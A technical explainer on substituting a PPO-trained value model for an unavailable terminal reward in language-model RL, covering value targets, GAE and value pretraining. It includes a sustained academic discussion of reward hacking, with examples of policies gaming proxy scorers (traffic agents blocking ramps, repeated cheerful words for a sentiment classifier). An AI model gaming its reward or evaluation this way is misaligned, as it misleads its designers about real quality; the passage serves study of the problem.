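# Using a value model in place of the terminal reward when no reward model is available

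## What are terminal rewards, reward models and value models?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes once, at the end of the answer, and is then called a terminal reward. It comes from either a trained network, called a reward model, or a fixed checking rule. Many training runs also produce a value model, a second network that predicts the final score from unfinished text. When the original scorer is unavailable, an engineer can use the value model's output in place of the score. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes this substitution for language models in an appendix.

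### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to give a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the *state* $s_t$, the next token is the *action* $a_t$, and the language model is the *policy*, the rule that gives each action a probability. The policy is written $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights.

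Call the prompt $w$ and the tokens of the answer $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens, so $s_1$ is the bare prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the prompt with the finished answer. A prompt with an unfinished answer is a *prefix*. (Nothing uncertain happens between picking a token and reaching the next state, unlike in robotics, where the same motor command can have different results.)

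The reward in this setting is sparse. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines it as zero for every token except the special token that closes the answer, whose reward is the score of the whole response. This score is the *terminal reward*, $r(s_{T+1})$.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes systems that treat the complete answer as a single action with a single reward, instead of treating each token as a separate action. This works well enough for many purposes, but it leaves no intermediate point at which to estimate how well the answer is going, which is the purpose of a value model.

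### Scoring a finished answer

A *reward model* is a learned function that takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns one number. Developers build one when nobody can write down a rule for what they want, as with a clear explanation or a polite refusal. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then took a language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single score, using the loss

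$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

for each pair of answers to a prompt $x$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore means that the model gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being the one a person would prefer. Only the gaps carry meaning. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the researchers shifted the scale until answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

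For some tasks, a rule can compute the reward. Lambert gives the example of a prompt to sum all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the rule can be a set of unit tests that run the model's function on known inputs (the tenth Fibonacci number should be 55) and give a reward of 1 if every test passes. Some setups give partial credit. These *rule-based checkers* need no training, but they do need the right answer or a set of tests to check against.

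Both kinds of scorer are for complete text. A reward model will output a number for half an answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that reward models usually haven't been trained on partial text.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A *value model*, $V(s)$, is a network that predicts the future reward if a particular policy continues from text $s$. Suppose a prompt asks for 12 × 15 + 7 × 8, the answer so far is "12 × 15 = 180, and 7 × 8 =", and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy completes this answer 1,000 times and about 600 of the completions reach the correct total, 236, the value of that prefix is about 0.6.

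With a 0/1 reward, the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct, and it changes as the text grows. It rises close to 1 if the next token is "56" and falls close to 0 if the next token is "54". It may not reach 0, because some continuations will correct the mistake. Changes this large also occur in real solutions. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated values by having a policy finish the same solution many times from different points. In one solution, a false claim that x = 0 was the only solution lowered the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points. In another, a correct counting step raised it by 43 points.

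The definition specifies "a particular policy" because the value of a half-finished answer depends on which model will finish it. A model that is better at arithmetic might succeed from the same prefix 95% of the time, whereas the finished answer "236" earns a 1 no matter which model wrote it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore include the policy's size and average success rate in the value model's prompt. They also found that GPT-5, though far stronger than the model being evaluated, estimated these probabilities poorly without such information, since predicting how often another model will fail at mathematics is a different skill from being good at it.

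Two models related to the value model appear often in the literature, and their names are easy to confuse. A *process reward model* scores whether each step of the reasoning is sound. An *outcome reward model* predicts at every token whether the answer will end up correct, so it closely resembles a value model with a 0/1 reward. Lambert distinguishes these two by their training data. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value model normally learns from the current policy's own answers and has to change as that policy changes. He also warns that "value" in this field can mean a moral principle, but here it always means a forecast of reward.

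### How PPO trains a policy and a value model together

Value models usually come from *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy and a value model together.

When PPO trains a language model against a reward model, it does not normally maximise the terminal reward alone. A policy free to change in any direction can drift into strange text that happens to score well. To discourage this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model* $p_{\theta_0}$, and subtract a charge at each token for moving away from it. This is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu and colleagues write the resulting *step reward* as

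$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)} & \text{for } t < T \\[2ex] -\beta \log \dfrac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)} + r(s_{T+1}) & \text{for } t = T \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. They used $\beta = 0.15$ in two of their tasks. At that price, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference model gives 0.25 costs 0.15 × ln 2, or about 0.10. A token that the policy has made *less* likely earns a refund, but on average, over text that the policy itself samples, the charge is never negative.

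The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of step rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Work on language models nearly always sets it to exactly 1, because the score concerns the response as a whole and there is no good reason to give early tokens less credit for it. The return is then the final score minus whatever KL charges remain, and the value model's job is to predict it: $V(s_t)$ estimates the average of $G_t$ over the ways the policy might continue. So the reading of value as a plain probability of success holds exactly only when there is no KL penalty. (That case is now common. According to Lambert, many teams training models to reason against checkers have switched the penalty off.)

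PPO then runs in a loop. The policy writes a batch of answers, the scorer gives each one its terminal reward, and the algorithm computes the return at every token. It subtracts the value model's prediction from the return to get the *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, which measures how much better the answer turned out than predicted. In the arithmetic example, with no KL penalty, the token right after the prefix gets an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the solution ends correctly and −0.6 if it ends wrongly. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability past a set margin in one round. The value model trains on the same answers by reducing the squared error $(V(s_t) - G_t)^2$. The updated policy then writes the next batch. In this basic version of PPO,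 the value model never replaces the terminal reward, because every $G_t$ includes the real $r(s_{T+1})$ and the prediction is only a baseline.

In training algorithms, the value model is often called the *critic*. It can be a separate full-sized network or something much smaller. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the policy and value model are two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the *value head* as a small layer attached to the policy that outputs a single number. The InstructGPT team instead initialised the value model with the reward model's weights. Many later implementations do the same, and Liu and colleagues cite this practice as a reason to think the substitution is sensible.

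Not every training run produces a value model. Many groups have moved from PPO to simpler methods, chiefly GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline. Shan and colleagues attribute the shift to the difficulty and expense of training an accurate value model at this scale. However, the simpler methods give every token in an answer the same credit, including the correct early steps of a solution that goes wrong at the end. This is the main reason several groups returned to value models in 2026.

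### What is left after training

A scorer is still useful after training. Its simplest use is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt from the policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so all of the improvement comes from selecting among the answers. But best-of-n needs a scorer, and after training there may be no obvious one available.

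Most developers deploy only the policy. Liu and colleagues observed that the value model is usually unavailable after training because whoever trained it either didn't save its weights or didn't release them. The reward model can be unavailable too, and they assumed it was in three of their four tasks. In one, a model wrote background knowledge to help another model answer a question, and computing the reward required the correct answer, which is unknown for real questions. The other two tasks were to generate text with a chosen sentiment and text with low toxicity. Reward models for these tasks existed and worked, but the researchers treated the score as the final objective and so didn't use it during generation. A reward model can also be available without the constants used to rescale its output during training, in which case its scores don't match the scale on which the value model was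 trained.

If the value model is still available, it has already learned to predict the missing reward model's scores. The policy learned from those scores too, but it outputs token probabilities, and a likely answer isn't necessarily a good one. This is why the value model's output is used in place of the terminal reward.

One of the value model's two uses is at inference, when the policy is producing answers for people to read. The value model can guide the choice of tokens as an answer is generated, choose among finished answers in best-of-n, or replace the terminal reward in value-guided tree search, which looks several tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Liu and colleagues proposed this last use, but noted that PPO does not train the value model to match the score of a finished answer.

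The other use is in training, where the policy learns from the value model's predictions instead of from observed scores. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that classical actor-critic methods take the value function as their main learning signal, whereas most language-model algorithms that have a value function use it only as a baseline for observed rewards. The value model's errors matter more when it supplies the signal itself. A poor baseline makes learning noisier but, as Shan and colleagues note, leaves the objective unchanged on average. Without a baseline's observed rewards, nothing corrects the value model's mistakes, and the policy will learn them too.

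## When is a learned reward model the target, and when is it only a proxy?

In the appendix where they propose the substitution, Liu and colleagues say a reward model might be unavailable at inference because, for example, it is "the final goal to optimize for rather than being a proxy". A *target* is the function whose score the designer wants to raise, and a *proxy* is a function the designer uses because it usually agrees with the target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of proxies, such as step counts for health and citation counts for good research.

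The remark seems odd at first, because if a designer only wants a high score from a function that anyone can download, the obvious choice is to run it.

### Why a target would be off limits

The likely reason is to keep the evaluation fair, though Liu and colleagues don't say so. In their sentiment task, a language model has to continue a gloomy prompt cheerfully, or a cheerful one gloomily. The same public classifier supplies the reward during training and grades the results. If it also chose which continuation to submit, the final grade would count its mistakes as successes.

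Grading a method with the same classifier that selected its outputs can greatly inflate the grade. Suppose 10 of 100 continuations are cheerful, and the classifier labels any continuation correctly 90% of the time. It approves 9 of the 10 cheerful continuations and 9 of the other 90. A method that submits only approved continuations gets a grade of 100%, although only half of its submissions are cheerful. If a second classifier, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, selects the submissions instead, half are still cheerful, and the original classifier gives the correct grade of 50%.

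A value model falls between these two pickers. It learned from the classifier's scores, so both it and the policy probably share some of the classifier's mistakes. Keeping the classifier out of the last step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, which is one reason to have people rate the text as well.

Liu and colleagues did try selecting with the off-limits classifier as a comparison. Choosing the best of several samples by the classifier's score raised the share of continuations with the desired sentiment from 52% to 72%, while choosing by the value model gave 51%. Using the classifier was therefore technically possible. But the same classifier graded the results, so its grades alone can't show how much of the 20-point gain was real.

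This reason applies only during the evaluation. A company that wanted only high classifier scores would have no reason to leave the classifier out of its product. Treating the reward model as the final goal is a rule for running a fair experiment, and anyone who substitutes a value model in a deployed system needs a different justification.

### Other reasons a scorer is missing

Some scorers need information that is available only during training. The reward in Liu and colleagues' knowledge task and a checker for mathematics problems both need an answer key, which users don't have when they ask a question. This is the strongest case for using a value model instead, because it can estimate the chance of success from the text alone.

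A preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, and it doesn't need an answer key. Liu and colleagues trained their own for the chatbot task, and they list no replacement for its score. When a preference model is missing, the reason is usually practical.

Sometimes a reward model is unavailable because its owner hasn't released the weights. The toxicity task used the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text without giving outside users access to the network itself. Liu and colleagues followed the set-up of the sentiment and toxicity experiments in *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which notes that its results reflect the version of the API that Google hosted between January and May 2022. If Google has since replaced that version, nobody outside the company can call the scorer that defined the original task.

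Querying or hosting the reward model during search can also be impractical. The sentiment search ran 50 simulations for each token and generated up to 20 tokens, so one continuation could take 1,000 simulations, and the 25 continuations evaluated per prompt could take 25,000. Only simulations that reach a finished text need the terminal reward, so there are fewer calls than simulations, but there could still be too many for a remote service that limits its users. Running the reward model locally avoids that limit but takes up memory. In the chatbot task, the reward model had 7 billion parameters, as many as the policy and the value model.

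Finally, the reward model may be at hand while its scale is lost. Some implementations of PPO rescale the terminal reward before training on it:

$$r(s_{T+1}) \leftarrow \frac{r(s_{T+1}) - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the initial policy's scores on the training set. The value model learns to predict the rescaled scores. If $\mu_0 = 3$ and $\sigma_0 = 2$, a raw score of 4 becomes 0.5. Someone who has the reward model but not the constants will compare a raw 4 for a finished answer with a prediction of 0.8 for an unfinished one, and choose the finished answer even though its rescaled score is lower. Liu and colleagues recommend using the value model to score both answers in this situation. Missing constants are also the easiest loss to repair, since anyone who still has the initial policy and the training prompts can estimate them again.

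### Reward hacking as a relation between two reward functions

A policy can hack a scorer only if the scorer is a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by satisfying the objective exactly as specified. Calling the behavior unintended requires comparing the objective as written with what its designers wanted from it.

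Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this comparison precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under $R_2$. The pair $R_1, R_2$ is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

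In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one score and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is 1 for each room it cleans out of the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns twice the true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms.

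But this changes if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 from both functions. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns on average 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When every randomising policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the argument starts with a policy that is best under both functions and one that is worst under both. A mixture follows one of these two policies, chosen by a weighted coin flip at the start. As the weight on the best policy grows, the mixture's return rises steadily from lowest to highest under both functions, so any other policy has the same return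 as some mixture under $R_1$ and some mixture under $R_2$. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one function and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, each policy must therefore have the same matching mixture under both functions, so both produce the same ranking.

A language model is a randomising policy, since it gives some probability to every token. The theorem covers more policies than any one network can represent, but it suggests that a proxy with any real disagreement with its target will be hackable. Hackable means only that a bad pair of policies exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find it.

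The definition also has no notion of a sensible proxy. If someone rewarded a model for the exact opposite of what they wanted, the result would be terrible, but few people would call it reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare everything with a *base policy*, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. To count as a proxy, $\tilde{R}$ must correlate positively with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde{R}$ earns less true reward than the base policy does:

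$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars imitate human driving. Cars trained only to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

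If the proxy and the target are the same function, hacking is impossible by definition. Skalse and colleagues' condition would require $J(\pi)$ to be both lower and higher than $J(\pi')$, and under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the best policy for $R$ can't earn less $R$ than the base policy. For example, if a designer declares that the only aim is a high score from the sentiment classifier, a policy that writes "wonderful, wonderful, wonderful" and scores 0.99 has succeeded.

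However, this applies only to the original scorer $r$. When a value model $V$ replaces $r$, $V$ is a proxy and $r$ is still the target. A search that raises $V$ can therefore lower $r$, even if everyone agrees that $r$ is exactly what they want.

### Does anyone really want the score?

A designer can declare any function to be the target. One way to test whether it is the target is to ask if the designer would count any high-scoring text as a success.

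The sentiment classifier is only a proxy. Lu and colleagues want to build chatbots that express a particular emotion, but their classifier was trained on short extracts of film reviews and applied to continuations of general web text. Both they and Liu and colleagues also measured fluency and diversity, and asked people which of two texts had more of the desired sentiment. These extra measurements would be unnecessary if the classifier's score were the whole aim. It is reasonable to treat the score as the target when comparing methods on a benchmark, but in few other cases.

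The toxicity score has a similar weakness. Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, so its score is an estimate of how people would react. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score is imperfect and reflects some social biases. Their results also show how much it can differ from human ratings. They compared their method, Quark, with an older method, DAPT, on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. By Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 continuations was 3.5% for Quark and 36% for DAPT. Human raters who compared single continuations found Quark's less toxic in 12% of pairs and DAPT's less toxic in another 12%. These measures aren't equivalent, because a method's rare toxic outputs may seldom appear in a sample of pairs, so Perspective's scores may still be right. When the raters compared Quark with the original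 GPT-2, they did agree with the scores, finding Quark less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2 less toxic in 7%.

Answer keys come closest to passing the test, since most people who ask a mathematics question want the correct answer. But if the correct answer is "77", a checker gives the same reward of 1 to a model that added up the primes and to a model that guessed. The reward in the knowledge task is further from what people want. It measures how much a statement helps one question-answering model, so a false statement could earn a high reward by pushing that model towards the correct option.

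Treating a learned reward model as the target is hardest to justify for preference models, because they are built to predict what people would choose. Researchers sometimes do it anyway because human labels are hard to obtain. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used StarlingRM-34B, an open reward model trained on AI feedback, as their "gold" standard. They trained policies on a handwritten formula that multiplied an answer's length, its share of unrepeated three-word sequences and its relevance to the question. The gold score rose with the formula's score, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. The formula does not measure accuracy, so a rising gold score is poor evidence that answers are becoming more accurate.

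Laidlaw and colleagues likewise used a large reward model as the "true" reward in their language-model experiment. They chose not to train a policy directly on it because they found that a policy could hack it with enough optimisation. A policy cannot hack a reward model that is itself the target, so they must have been judging the policy's answers by some further standard.

### The view that every scorer is a proxy

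Some researchers would reject the declaration in every case. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^\star(x, y)$ for what developers actually want from an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x, y)$ for the reward they train on. They call the difference the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x, y) = r^\star(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y)$$

They argue that every common scorer has such a gap because each one reduces many concerns to a single number. A preference model merges different people's values and can reward an authoritative tone. An AI judge passes on its own biases. A checker for final answers does not assess how the model reached them.

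Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that people's preferences are too complex to write down. They measure in bits how much information a reward function conveys about those preferences. A choice between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so even a large preference dataset may leave most of what its designers care about unspecified. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that a reward for a narrow task is itself a proxy for the designer's broader values, and they conclude from their theorem that the two will be hackable.

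This seems right as a description of scorers, but it doesn't follow that optimising any of them will do harm. Neth gives a simple model with two good things, happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). Their true value is $x + y$, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. If only happiness is measurable and someone maximises it, they end up with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. That total of 4.25 is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, even though all the beauty is gone. Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on the starting point and on how far the unmeasured things can fall.

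The amount of optimisation matters too. Marklund and colleagues note that most known reward hacking is benign, and their results about catastrophe concern agents far more capable than a GPT-2 model writing 20 tokens. Treating $r^\star$ as the only target is also impractical because nobody can compute it, so researchers who want to measure anything have to choose another function and treat it as the target for the time being.

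It is therefore more useful to treat "target" as a scorer's role in a particular use than as a fixed property. The same sentiment classifier is the target in a benchmark and a proxy in a customer-service chatbot. In the chatbot, a value model that replaces the classifier is a proxy for a proxy. It can mispredict the classifier's score, and that score can fail to reflect how customers would feel. Checking the value model against the classifier will detect only the first kind of error.

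### What a trained policy pursues

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses "target" in another sense, to mean what a trained network pursues, whereas the distinction between target and proxy concerns what its designer wants. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning with algorithms such as PPO will not, in general, produce such agents.

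Turner's reason is that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has mostly been processing trash and cans, so training strengthens behaviour that deals with trash. The network wasn't computing how to get the button pressed, so training didn't strengthen that. If the robot later learns about the button, its training has given it no particular drive to seize the button. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected animals for reproductive fitness without making them pursue fitness as a goal.

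Turner allows that reward might become a secondary goal, and he says he had not analysed how pretraining a language model affects his argument. This gap is significant because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

But even if Turner is completely right, a policy can still hack a sentiment classifier. The policy needn't represent the classifier or have any goal that involves it. If the classifier gives high scores to stock cheerful phrases, PPO will make those phrases more likely. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the metric by which others judge it. Reward hacking, as Skalse and Laidlaw and their colleagues define it, depends only on the metrics.

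Turner also argues that a reward function is best understood as a tool for shaping a network, not as a statement of how good each outcome is. This is a reasonable view of training, where a designer might choose a reward because it teaches well, even if it doesn't match their preferences. It fits poorly when a scorer is used to choose between finished answers. Best-of-n sampling treats the score as a measure of how good each answer is and picks the highest-scoring sample, whatever the policy has learned to pursue.

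## What does a value model learn about a finished answer?

A value model that replaces a missing reward model has to score finished answers. But PPO trains it only on partial answers, so its scores for finished ones are extrapolated from what it learned on partial ones.

### The targets in PPO

Suppose a prompt asks whether 7 is prime, and the policy replies with three tokens: "Yes", a full stop, and the end token. The scorer gives the finished answer a reward of 1. The KL coefficient β is 0.1, and the log-ratios of the three tokens (the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's) are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

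PPO first computes the step rewards. The step reward is −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02 for "Yes" and −0.05 for the full stop. For the end token, it is the terminal reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.03, or 0.97. The value model's target at each state is the return, which is the sum of the step rewards from that state to the end.

| State | Answer so far | Next token | Step reward | Target for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
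| $s_1$ | (empty) | Yes | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| $s_2$ | Yes | . | −0.05 | 0.92 |
| $s_3$ | Yes. | end token | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $s_4$ | Yes. (ended) | none | none | none |

If the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its errors are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.27, and the squared errors add up to about 0.34. PPO adjusts the network's weights to reduce that sum. Other answers to the same prompt will earn different returns, so $V(s_1)$ settles near the average return.

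Nothing in the loss concerns $s_4$. In *TPPO*, for instance, Wang and colleagues sum the value loss over positions 1 to T, and the finished answer is at position T+1. They set its value to zero by convention. The zero follows from the definition, since a value is the reward still to come and no reward comes after the end. It also prevents double counting. Many PPO implementations build the advantage from one-step errors:

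$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the end token, this is 0.97 + $V(s_4)$ − $V(s_3)$. The step reward already includes the scorer's 1, so setting $V(s_4)$ to 1 would count that reward twice. The software therefore sets $V(s_4)$ to zero instead of using the network's output.

A value model that had fully learned the textbook definition of value would output 0 for every finished answer, good or bad, so it would be useless as a replacement for the terminal reward. The substitution can work only because PPO never trains the network to output 0 for finished answers.

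### Extrapolating past the last target

The network still outputs a number for $s_4$. It uses the same weights at every position, so its output there will probably resemble its output for similar text. "Yes." has a target of 0.97, and the end token doesn't change the answer's meaning, so an output near 0.97 is plausible.

However, the value model may not keep much information about the answer at the end token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reading of OpenAI's 2019 code, notes that language models of this kind usually pretrain on many documents joined together, with end tokens between them. The text after an end token is then unrelated to the text before it, so pretraining does little to make the network keep information about the previous text at that position. PPO's value loss doesn't do this either. Training on nearby positions may fix the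 problem, but it isn't guaranteed to.

We could instead use $V(s_T)$, the prediction just before the end token, because PPO does train it. Suppose there is no KL penalty, stopping now earns 1, and continuing earns 0.2 on average. If the policy stops with probability 0.9, $V(s_T)$ should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which is close to the finished answer's score of 1. But if the policy stops with probability 0.1, it should be only 0.28. So $V(s_T)$ works for answers that end where the policy would normally end them, but a search that tries unusual endings will produce many that don't.

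### Which token the software reads

A decoder-only network, such as GPT, can output one number at every token, based on the text up to and including that token. $V(s_1)$ is therefore the output at the last token of the prompt, $V(s_T)$ is the output at the token before the end token, and $V(s_{T+1})$ is the output at the end token.

Training code doesn't keep that last number. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, keeps one value per response token and masks out everything after the end token. An answer of T tokens therefore has T values, one for each state from $s_1$ to $s_T$.

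The search code, however, needs the value at the end token. According to its instructions, the plugin that Liu and colleagues released requires a decoder-only value model that returns a single number per text. The natural output to return is the one at the last token, because only that output depends on the whole text. In a finished answer the last token is the end token, so the search then relies on the one output for which PPO provided no target.

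Reward models usually give their score at the end of the text, but the exact token varies. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, the code runs the reward model over the whole text and keeps only the output at the end token. OpenAI's 2019 code always sampled 24 tokens and took the reward from the last one, whether or not the text had ended. Hugging Face describes OpenAI's later summarisation code as taking the reward one token *before* the end token, while Huang and colleagues describe it as using the end token. A difference of one position hardly matters in ordinary training, but it does matter to someone who hopes that a value model has kept a reward model's ability to score text at a particular token.

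### The case for inherited weights

That hope is the main defence of using the value model in place of the terminal reward. Liu and colleagues concede that PPO doesn't train $V(s_{T+1})$, but note that value models are commonly initialised from the reward model's weights.

This argument holds exactly at the start of PPO if the value model is a full copy of the reward model, because the two then give the same output for the same finished answer. The value model only has to keep its existing ability to score finished answers.

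But the defence doesn't seem to cover the experiments that used the substitution. Liu and colleagues report starting the value model from the reward model only for the chatbot task, where they don't list the substitution. They used the substitution for sentiment, toxicity and background knowledge. The sentiment scorer was a DistilBERT classifier, whose weights would not fit into a value model built on GPT-2. Google keeps the toxicity scorer's weights private, and the knowledge task's scorer needed an answer key, so neither could supply a network that scored the text alone.

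Their search still improved results on all three tasks. Either extrapolation gave usable scores for finished texts, or those scores rarely determined which token the search selected. The second explanation is plausible for sentiment and toxicity, because the search generated at most 20 tokens, so some texts probably reached the limit without an end token.

The practice that Liu and colleagues cite has also become less common. An earlier NVIDIA guide advised developers to start the critic from the reward model so that it would give useful feedback early in training. *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, NVIDIA's guide to its current library, configures the critic to start from the same model as the policy, with an added value head. Its default example is mathematics with a checker, which has no weights to copy. OpenAI's 2019 code set the value head's weights and bias to zero instead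 of using the reward model's weights, so every prediction began at 0.

### The same weights on unfinished answers

Inherited weights can also do harm, because a reward model learns to score text only at the end token. Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's output at every token of one summary, which began "Been with GF for 5" and ended "leave me alone?". The output was −4.87 at the first token and −7.04 at "for". It rose to −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark, and 0.65 at the end token, which was the summary's score. They found mostly negative outputs before the end token with every policy and reward model they examined.

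The number −4.87 is clearly wrong as a forecast of the final score. The policy that wrote "Be" went on to write a summary that scored 0.65, and most of its other continuations would probably have scored far above −4.87 too. The number is low because the text is so incomplete.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced a training failure to this error. Their models wrote long chains of reasoning before answering mathematics questions. When they initialized the value model from a reward model and ran ordinary PPO, the responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. A checker scored only the final answer, so the reward was unlikely to favor short responses, leaving the advantages as the likely cause.

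Ordinary PPO here means PPO with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the one-step errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often set to 0.95. When λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is again the return minus $V(s_t)$.

When λ is lower, a value model whose predictions climb along every answer gives early tokens an undeserved bonus. Suppose a 100-token answer has no KL penalty, and the predictions rise by 0.05 per token, from −4.95 at $s_1$ to 0 at $s_{100}$. Each step before the last has an error of +0.05 only because the text has become more complete. The checker gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage is 1.00 for a correct answer and 0.99 for a wrong one. The last token's advantage is +1 or −1,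 as it should be. PPO would therefore reinforce the opening of a wrong answer almost as strongly as the opening of a correct one.

Yuan and colleagues found this correlation between position and advantage in their own runs, and argue that it made the model favour early tokens and so write shorter answers. They don't derive in detail why favouring early tokens would shorten answers. The better evidence is that the length collapse disappeared once they corrected the value model's starting point.

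Their correction, *value pretraining*, freezes the policy and samples many answers from it. The value model trains on those answers' actual returns until its predictions stop improving, and the policy starts learning only after that.

In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues report that value pretraining and a change to λ raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, from 5.6 to 49.0. Those two scores come from different context lengths. With an 8,000-token context, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 and the full method scored 41.9, which is still a very large gain, and value pretraining without the change to λ reached 29.4. With a 16,000-token context, the full method reached 48.8. *VAPO*, a 2025 follow-up by Yue, Yuan and colleagues at the same company, also supports value pretraining. Its full recipe scored 60, but only 11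 without value pretraining.

These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues, who also initialized their value model from the reward model and recommend doing so because it improves the policy's first updates. Answer length probably explains most of the difference. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, while the reasoning answers could run to thousands, so the bias could build up much further. Their value model also started with weights from the network that supplied the reward. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the policy with a checker, so their value model started with weights trained to produce a different score.

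### Reward decay

The second problem Yuan and colleagues identified concerns the value model's own targets. In the three-token example, each target was the full return, which is what λ = 1 gives. Many implementations use the same λ for the value targets as for the advantages. Without a KL penalty, the target then becomes

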